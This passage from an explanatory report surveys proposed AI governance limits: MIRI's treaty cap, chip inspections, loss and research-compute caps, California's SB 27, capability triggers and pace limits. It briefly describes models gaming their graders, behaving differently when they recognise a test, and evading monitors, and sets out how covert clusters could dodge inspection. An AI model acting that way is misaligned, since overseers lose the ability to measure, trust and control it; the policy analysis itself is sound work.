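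Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. States could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors could also treat an unfamiliar method in the code of an approved training run as evidence of illegal research. However, the estimate of the number of skilled people dates from 2025, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. A secret project may therefore need fewer experts than the draft treaty assumes, which would make its research ban harder to enforce.

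The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

### Why the ban starts below existing models

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would prevent developers from repeating some they have already done. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI had several reasons to choose a lower limit, although it did not consider even the much larger models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense.

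One is the delay before a treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one or two years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that period would be equivalent to a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. That is about the size of the DeepSeek and OpenAI runs, so much of the apparent margin would be gone before the ban began.

MIRI also thought the best models of 2025 might be close to having dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If many people had a copy of an AI that could do such research, the research ban would also be harder to verify. Since nobody knew how far away these abilities were, MIRI preferred to keep new models below the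 existing frontier. People would still have the old models, so they would lose less under the ban.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce, however, because inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. MIRI acknowledged this but gave it little weight.

Progress since 2025 has reduced the proposed limit's safety margin. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Flash took only two and a half times the compute the limit allows, and when the model uses extra compute to reason before answering, it comes close to a model with four times its training compute on reasoning tasks. If the treaty started now, the limit might have to be lower than 10^24 to give the same protection.

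### An earlier treaty and a higher cap

A draft treaty from 2023 had already proposed a global ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers training models above a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have had to show that they had proper safeguards. The treaty was stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, in that it also banned the possession and use of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 had been trained with about twenty times that amount, so countries would have had to give up a product that millions of people used.

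The 2023 draft included much less on enforcement. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, and would later negotiate the rules for outside inspections and the agency to carry them out. The parties would meet in Geneva every year to review the threshold, and any of them could withdraw with six months' notice.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes a cap a thousand times higher. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His cap would forbid any AI that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s or whose output took more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was more than anyone had used to train a model, so the cap would not have stopped any existing work.

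*Keep the Future Human* also counts compute more broadly than usual. Its *Appendixes* include every computation that could have changed the output, such as preparing the data and running the finished model, but exclude failed experiments that people discard. If a model learned from a larger model's output, the larger model's training compute is added to the smaller model's total, so a developer could not use distillation to get under the cap.

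The speed limit is meant to restrict what a developer can do with many copies of a model. The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips running at full 16-bit speed, or of 100,000 human brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. This would still allow a great deal of automated research. Ten thousand agents the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each producing 100 tokens a second, would perform about 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the limit. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, although its model may be much larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

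| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight starts at | Limit on running AI | Models that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No use of models above 10^24 FLOP | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No fixed number | Allowed, with post-training up to 10^23 FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s | Allowed, since all were below the cap |

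Aguirre intends the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that they would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless they were set quite low. To address that risk, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

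With Barnett's distribution converted to 2026 algorithms, there is about a 12 percent chance that the threshold for transformative AI is below Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, and a 1.4 percent chance that it is below MIRI's cap of 10^24. An outside estimate in *my picture of the present in ai*, a discussion on LessWrong, puts the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's cap would therefore roughly freeze the size of the largest training runs, while MIRI's would reduce it by a factor of several hundred or more.

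### How inspectors would check

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared data center, or to declare the one it is already in. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. It would announce transfers 14 days ahead and keep broken chips on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

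To find undeclared clusters, governments would use sales records, data on electricity use, satellite images and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site.

They would then track new chips from the factory to the data center. This is feasible because few companies make the important parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. China is developing its own supply chain, so its cooperation would be essential.

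The final step is to check how people use the declared chips. The same chips can run a finished model for customers, which would be legal, or train a large new one, which would not. Large training runs need chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors could limit the connections between them. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, which differ between the two kinds of work. The operator would declare what each chip had done, and inspectors would rerun some of those jobs to check that the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

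Measurements from outside the chips may miss reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. The chips need to exchange data mainly when they update the model's parameters. Inspectors would therefore depend more on the declared jobs and the reruns.

Aguirre proposes that the chips do more of the checking themselves. A chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that allows it to run only approved software and connect only to approved chips. A remote authority could license a fixed amount of computation at a time, and the chip would stop when the license ran out. The authority could also confirm a chip's rough location from how quickly it responded to a signal, since no signal travels faster than light. Phones already use similar security features. With these checks built into the chips, inspectors might need less access to data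 centers.

The chips are hard to secure against a government that owns them and wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that securing them would take two to five years of development, and they know of little progress since. Until the chips are secure, they expect inspectors to need access to the chips themselves.

### Sixteen chips for two years

The 16-chip limit follows from how long an illegal run would take on chips that nobody monitors. For n chips with a peak speed of s, running at a fraction u of that speed, a run of C FLOP takes

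time = C / (n × s × u)

MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. An H100's 8-bit peak is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen chips at half that speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in 730 days. MIRI thinks a two-year run would be unprecedented and might attract attention. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take five years.

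A covert cluster could exceed the limit. The next table combines the same formula with MIRI's rough judgments of how hard clusters of each size would be to find.

| H100 chips | Chance of discovery | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Probably not reliable | 730 days | 200 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
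| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hundred hidden chips, costing around $3 million, could break the ban on 10^24 FLOP training runs in four months. This ban is therefore much harder to enforce than one on 10^26 FLOP runs, which would need a cluster large enough for intelligence services to find. Someone could also connect many small, legal clusters. Fifty clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days if they worked together perfectly, although slow connections between buildings would make the run take longer. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

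Newer chips make computing power easier to hide because they fit the same amount into less space. Aguirre roughly estimates that about 100 Nvidia B200 chips can run AI as fast as 1,000 H100s. MIRI's limit is based on speed, so it covers the newer chips too.

Better algorithms shorten the illegal run. If efficiency tripled every year, 16 chips that need 730 days for a 10^24 FLOP run today could get the same result in 243 days after one year and 81 days after two. A cheater who waited a year to start would finish 608 days from now, sooner than one who started immediately. After a little over four years, the run would take about a week and need only 10^22 FLOP, a level at which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one within two and a half years.

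This is why MIRI insists on restricting research. If the restrictions worked, the 730 days would shrink slowly or not at all. A secret project with a small cluster would also benefit less from methods that help large runs most. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the made-up example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25.

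### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting post-training. Some took considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure would help competitors but thought the issue had become too important to keep the figure secret.

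backslashN argues that this is very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One example is Plan A, a proposal for an international pause under which developers would have to make their algorithmic advances public. Its authors reasoned that this would be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit those advances. If frontier models need less compute than they assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, draws the conclusion that secret projects are easier than Plan A allowed for, so the pause could not last as long.

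Vladimir Nesov notes that the strongest models may have used more, and replies that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take. Suppose Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new techniques have since made training three times as efficient. A developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2.

Under MIRI's assumptions, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about four months on 10,000 H100s, and a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes the same time on 30,000. MIRI expects intelligence services to be able to find clusters of either size, so the disclosure does not show that anyone could train a frontier model in secret today. But 10,000 chips is near the lower end of what MIRI thinks they can find. After two more years of threefold annual progress, the smaller run would need only about 1,100 chips, and MIRI is unsure whether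 inspectors would find a cluster of that size.

If frontier models need a third of the compute that the designers of a pause assumed, the pause loses the time algorithms take to improve threefold. That is one year if they improve threefold a year, and about six months if they improve tenfold a year. The loss matters a lot for a plan meant to gain only a few years. It could matter less under MIRI's draft, which restricts research and sets its ban at a hundredth of the level in Anthropic's statement.

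Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, so a secret project without its methods would probably need more than 10^26 FLOP to get the same result, at least until the methods leaked. Plan A would remove that obstacle by requiring the methods to be published. The disclosure is therefore a stronger argument against letting algorithms spread freely during a pause than against monitoring chips.

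### Compute as a proxy for risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker and others object that training compute is a poor measure of danger. MIRI lists the main objections. Better data and algorithms can make a small model more capable than a large one. Researchers understand the effects of pretraining much better than those of post-training and inference compute. There is still no standard way to count compute.

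Since Hooker wrote in 2024, comparisons such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-4 and o3 with GPT-4o have supported these objections. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR researcher who thinks compute alone is a worse basis for pacing AI than pretraining loss, because much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from efficiency gains.

Compute is also only indirectly related to harm. A small model that specializes in virology may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, and a model's risk depends on who can use it and for what. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers will miss some dangerous specialist models unless the law has a separate rule for them, as Biden's order had for biology.

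*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts most of this but defends compute as a first filter, because a regulator cannot test every model in the world. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, and large amounts cost so much that the threshold spares universities and small companies. Compute also has some connection to new abilities. Early versions of GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic, and the skill appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The regulator can examine the models above the threshold closely and release the harmless ones from further duties. It also needs a way to update the threshold.

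This answer works well for laws like the EU's, where covering a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get the closer examination. A regulator can reduce that problem by setting a lower threshold, as Anthropic recommends, or by adding models by name, as the EU can.

The defense does not extend to a ban. The law article describes a compute threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny "rather than an end in and of itself", while MIRI would use one to forbid training before anyone has examined the model. MIRI responds that compute would become a better proxy for ability under its treaty. Developers would have to use the algorithms that existed when the treaty began, and their data could improve only to a limited extent, so the remaining differences in ability would come mainly from compute. This is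 plausible for training runs that inspectors approve, but a secret project would ignore the restrictions on algorithms as well as the cap, and compute would then be as poor a guide to its models' ability as it is today.

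## Limits on loss, research compute, capability and pace

A cap on training compute doesn't stop developers from getting more ability out of each operation. In 2026 researchers, companies and legislators therefore proposed limits on other quantities, such as a model's pretraining loss or the share of a company's chips that may go to research. Most of these proposals focused on a handful of American companies and were meant to gain months or years, whereas MIRI's agreement could last for decades.

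Nearly all of these limits create an overhang, meaning unused potential in chips or algorithms that builds up under a limit and allows a sudden jump if the limit ends. Suppose developers train no larger models for two years, while each year algorithms become three times as efficient and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold. When the limit ends, developers will have algorithms nine times as efficient and eleven times as many chips, so they could train a model with about a hundred times as much effective compute. Someone could also leak or steal the unused algorithms while the limit is still in force.

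Delaying a training run can gain much less time than the length of the delay, because research continues in the meantime. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but continued smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland argues that a limit works much better if it slows research on algorithms as well as training runs.

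### A cap on pretraining loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. After reaching it, developers would agree on the next limit. He expects new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not set the limit there. OpenAI staff told critics that they were not making a specific proposal.

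Regulators would not have to keep lowering a loss cap to offset better pretraining algorithms, as they would with a compute cap. Better algorithms only make it cheaper to train a model to the permitted loss, although more developers could then afford to do so.

The companies do not yet measure loss in the same way. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. If it produced 30 percent more, a Claude model would have a loss of 0.54 on a text that an OpenAI model predicted equally well with a loss of 0.70. The Claude model would then seem far past a limit that the OpenAI model had barely reached. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily make a shared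 test set for all the companies. Pachocki's proposal does not name anyone to make the test set or to judge compliance.

Developers normally want low loss, but a cap would give them a reason to make it look high. Ivanov's hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z would pass any cap, but auditors would notice such a crude trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that could have an innocent explanation. A company might train on data that raises the measured loss, or replace next-token prediction with another objective, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling gaps in a text. Auditors would have to read the training code and inspect the data, and they might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages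 a model's performance on a known test set.

A developer can also obey the cap and get more ability from post-training. Kaplan supports sharing loss data but objects to using loss alone as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss indicates the least a model can do, not the most. For example, a cap of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. A loss cap could also lead companies to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may learn to satisfy whatever grades it instead of doing what people intended. Lorica reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train.

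If Ivanov's figure of 52 percent for progress at a fixed loss holds for the leading companies, a loss cap could at most halve the speed of progress. On Epoch AI's trend, the leading models gain 16.6 ECI points a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI that outperforms top experts would score 210. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so models would reach 210 in about two and a half years at the current pace, or in almost five years at 52 percent of that pace.

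That estimate could be too optimistic, because companies under a cap would move people and chips from pretraining to post-training. Progress at a fixed loss would then be faster than when they worked on both. The estimate could instead be too pessimistic if reinforcement learning soon exhausted what a given pretrained model can learn.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. If so, those AI researchers could probably build even more capable AI without lower loss, and the cap would have come too late. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that a lasting limit, or one that governments lifted gradually, might never allow such a burst. Companies could also amend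 a flawed standard more easily than create a new one. Larsen and colleagues would support the cap much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works with them on other proposals, is more critical. In a reply to Davidmanheim, he calls restricting which models a company may create a fundamentally bad approach, because the company keeps accumulating better algorithms. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

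Choosing the cap still requires some idea of where the danger begins. Pachocki lists four difficulties: companies are hard to compare, loss isn't linked to tests that would tell people what to do, progress also happens outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about the missing tests or the unknown minimum, because they want companies to slow down immediately. Anyone who agrees with them can set the cap at the lowest loss any company has reached. But letting companies continue until they are close to the transition requires knowing at what loss that happens, and Pachocki's window is a weak guide to it.

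### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Such research includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with either. The company could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or do safety research. The paper gives an example of how the allocation might change under a cap of about 20 percent.

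| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To show that it complied, a company would record every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user and the code or model involved. AI systems and human reviewers would identify the jobs that counted as capabilities research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the records.

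Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

A delay of about that length is plausible, because the cap limits only the share of compute that goes to research, and the amount can still grow with the company's total compute. A company that went from spending 66 percent of its compute on research to 15 percent would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.4. If its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 15 months. To keep research compute constant after that, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 15 percent to less than 5 percent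 within another year.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for software progress, in which cutting experimental compute by a factor of 4.4 with the same labor roughly halves the pace. But the cap also applies to the chips that run AI researchers. If AI did all the research, the cap would reduce both labor and experiments, and progress would fall to less than a quarter of its speed. The cap would therefore slow progress more as AI replaced human researchers, which is when a slowdown would matter most.

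*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from capability research to safety research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while moving it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best reduces the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

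This suggests that more safety research could achieve most of the benefit without a slowdown. However, Gan's regulator can delay each capability only up to a deadline, which excludes the long delays that MIRI wants. The model also assumes that more compute reliably produces knowledge that reduces the danger. If the main problems need many years of human thought, delay would be worth more than in the model.

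### Evading a research cap

A company could describe capabilities research as safety research. For example, work on making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that holds up when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI development, and they largely ignore projects that need little compute. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would discourage safety research and keep the public from using the models.

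*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serve outside users and 25 percent for transparent safety research. With limited exceptions, a company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety research. It would then gain little from using that compute to develop capabilities, because competitors could copy them.

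A company could also have an outside firm do the research, or use undeclared chips. The full version of the reallocation proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), acknowledges that the basic reporting method is not robust enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat. With stricter auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay at about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company with a 15 percent cap might use 21 percent, or 40 percent more than allowed.

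A regulator can set a research cap without knowing how much compute sets off the transition. The regulator chooses how much to slow research, and the slowdown applies wherever the threshold is. But without knowing the threshold, the regulator can't know whether the time gained will be enough.

### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would write a research cap into law. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The bill is still a proposal, and White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027.

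*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 27's two main restrictions, which would start on April 1, 2027. They would apply to the largest developers, those that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier research, and would have to wait a set time after training a model before using it to automate that research. The draft leaves both the percentage and the waiting time blank.

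Lifland and colleagues have advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support it. They hope it could gain a year or so, though they call that quite optimistic. Their main criticism is that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore do its AI research with many copies of a smaller model. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and if efficiency grows tenfold a year, a new model trained with that much compute will match one trained with 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. The bill would therefore become weaker over time because of its compute threshold, which a research cap does not inherently need.

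Enforcement would also be slow. The monthly compute reports would need independent verification only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap began, and until then the regulator could not audit companies itself. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and would presumably choose the method that made its research share look smallest. Startups could use the large developers' newest models for AI research without delay and pass the results back to those developers. The maximum fine would be $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day.

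The bill might also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a month after the restrictions would start, and the project's other forecasters have medians later that year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, fearing that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but that he now thinks waiting is riskier. Congress could still prevent the bill from taking effect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would for three years override state laws on developing AI models.

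### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a level of AI ability that, once reached, places new duties or restrictions on the developer. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for AI that accelerates AI research, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

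If a trigger depends on observed acceleration, the model causing the acceleration is already doing research by the time the company acts. A trigger based on expectations can take effect before then, but outsiders can't easily check a company's forecast. A less cautious company could look at the same evidence and decide it had not met the threshold. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have. If such evaluators had the right to publish their own conclusions, a company would find it harder to interpret its threshold however it liked.

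According to Faisal, Kaplan suggests three measures in place of a loss cap: a model's score on something like the ECI after post-training, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second is particularly useful because it connects the limit to the precautions. A score may be acceptable for a model that its developer can monitor reliably but too high for one that is harder to monitor.

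ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a much simpler trigger. By the time their models reach an ECI of 205, companies would have to spend a quarter of their compute on safety, and more at higher scores. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of construction costs. The 205 comes from comparing disasters. The Chernobyl accident cost about $700 billion, while the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd considers arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, cost $3 to $6 billion. GPT-6 Astra was then the strongest public model, at 169. If the potential damage doubles every 5 points, a disaster as large as Chernobyl becomes possible after another 34 to 39 points, at an ECI of 203 to 208.

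ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The starting point is also doubtful. The Jerusalem Post quoted the security executive Ori Segal in November 2026 as arguing that, apart from the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool, the attack needed no AI. And 205 is only 5 points below the AI Futures Project's figure of 210, or less than four months at the recent pace. ptd agrees that this is not enough and defends the proposal as something companies might accept, which could prepare the way for stricter rules.

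A regulator could also limit the capability of the models that companies use for AI research, without limiting which models they train. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in August that companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This is the waiting period in SB 27. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

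At 16.6 ECI points a year, a nine-month delay would leave researchers using models about 12 points behind the newest ones, and a 14-day delay would leave them less than one point behind. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point adds about 9 percent to research effort. By that estimate, the nine-month delay would reduce research effort to about a third of what the newest models would allow, and the 14-day delay would reduce it by about 6 percent.

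The August proposal also includes a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to keep it below a level such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month. Even that would add up to 11 percent in a year. Under this limit, a company could get credit for using a safer but less efficient design. But different assessors could reach very different estimates, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse such a subjective rule.

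A company that wants to stay below a limit has no reason to test its model with good tools, enough time to think or the most effective prompts. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. Private benchmarks and outside testers only partly solve these problems.

A capability trigger can be set without knowing how many FLOP the transition takes, so better algorithms do not make it outdated. But someone must decide which ability marks the transition. A trigger based on faster AI research comes closest to measuring the transition itself, but by the time it is clearly met, the transition has begun.

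### Limits on pace

A government could limit how much training compute grows each year instead of forbidding all runs above a fixed level. A proposal from 2023 would let the compute used for the largest training runs grow by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold, compared with about fivefold a year since 2020. A regulator would need to know only how much compute last year's largest run used and how much a developer planned to use.

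Better algorithms would make up for much of the lost compute. The table shows how long developers would take to get from 10^26 FLOP to an assumed threshold of 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms. In the last row, the limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude applies to effective compute.

| Rule | Years if algorithms improve threefold a year | Years if algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 3.4 | 2.4 |
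| Compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Compute stays constant | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Effective compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude | 20 | 20 |

Limiting effective compute would gain far more time, but it would force developers to shrink their training runs. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the largest permitted run would have to shrink by almost 50 percent a year. If they improved tenfold, it would have to shrink by more than 80 percent. Developers would have little reason to report their improvements honestly, since each one would reduce the compute they could use. They would also accumulate spare chips. If their stock grew 3.3-fold a year and training runs only 1.6-fold, spare capacity would grow about fortyfold relative to the permitted runs in five years, and developers could use it all at once if the limit ended.

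A limit on pace would apply even if nobody knew the threshold, and its effect on risk can be estimated from a probability distribution over the threshold. Suppose runs of 10^26 FLOP are safe. If effective compute grows 15-fold in the next year, Barnett's distribution, converted to 2026 algorithms, gives about a 7 percent chance of crossing the threshold. The chance falls to 3.5 percent if training compute grows only about 1.6-fold while algorithms improve threefold, and to 0.9 percent if effective compute grows about 1.6-fold. Slower growth would also give governments more time to notice warning signs before the next increase.

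A regulator could also limit the growth of capability, measured for instance by the average score on a set of benchmarks. Such a limit would include gains from algorithms, post-training and longer reasoning. Developers could get around it by improving abilities that the benchmarks did not cover, so the regulator would have to keep adding new tests.

Present measurements are too imprecise for a strict limit of this kind. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 16.6 points a year, that interval covers about five months of progress. A limit of about 9 points a year would return progress to roughly its pace before April 2024, and the same interval would then cover about nine months of allowed progress. A regulator could enforce such a limit over several years, but could hardly tell whether one new model had broken it.

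Legislators have nevertheless begun to write limits on pace into bills. SB 27 would let California's Office of Emergency Services set further limits on the rate of AI progress from July 2027. Mowshowitz reads this as a power that could include full speed limits and absolute limits on capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports on the federal SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace, the leading models would gain 25 ECI points in that time, more than half the gap between GPT-6 Astra's score and 210.

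At any steady pace, developers will eventually cross the threshold, wherever it is. Slowing down is enough if researchers can use the extra years to make the transition safe. If they can't, governments will have to replace the limit on pace with a fixed one before developers reach the threshold, which will require an estimate of where the threshold is.
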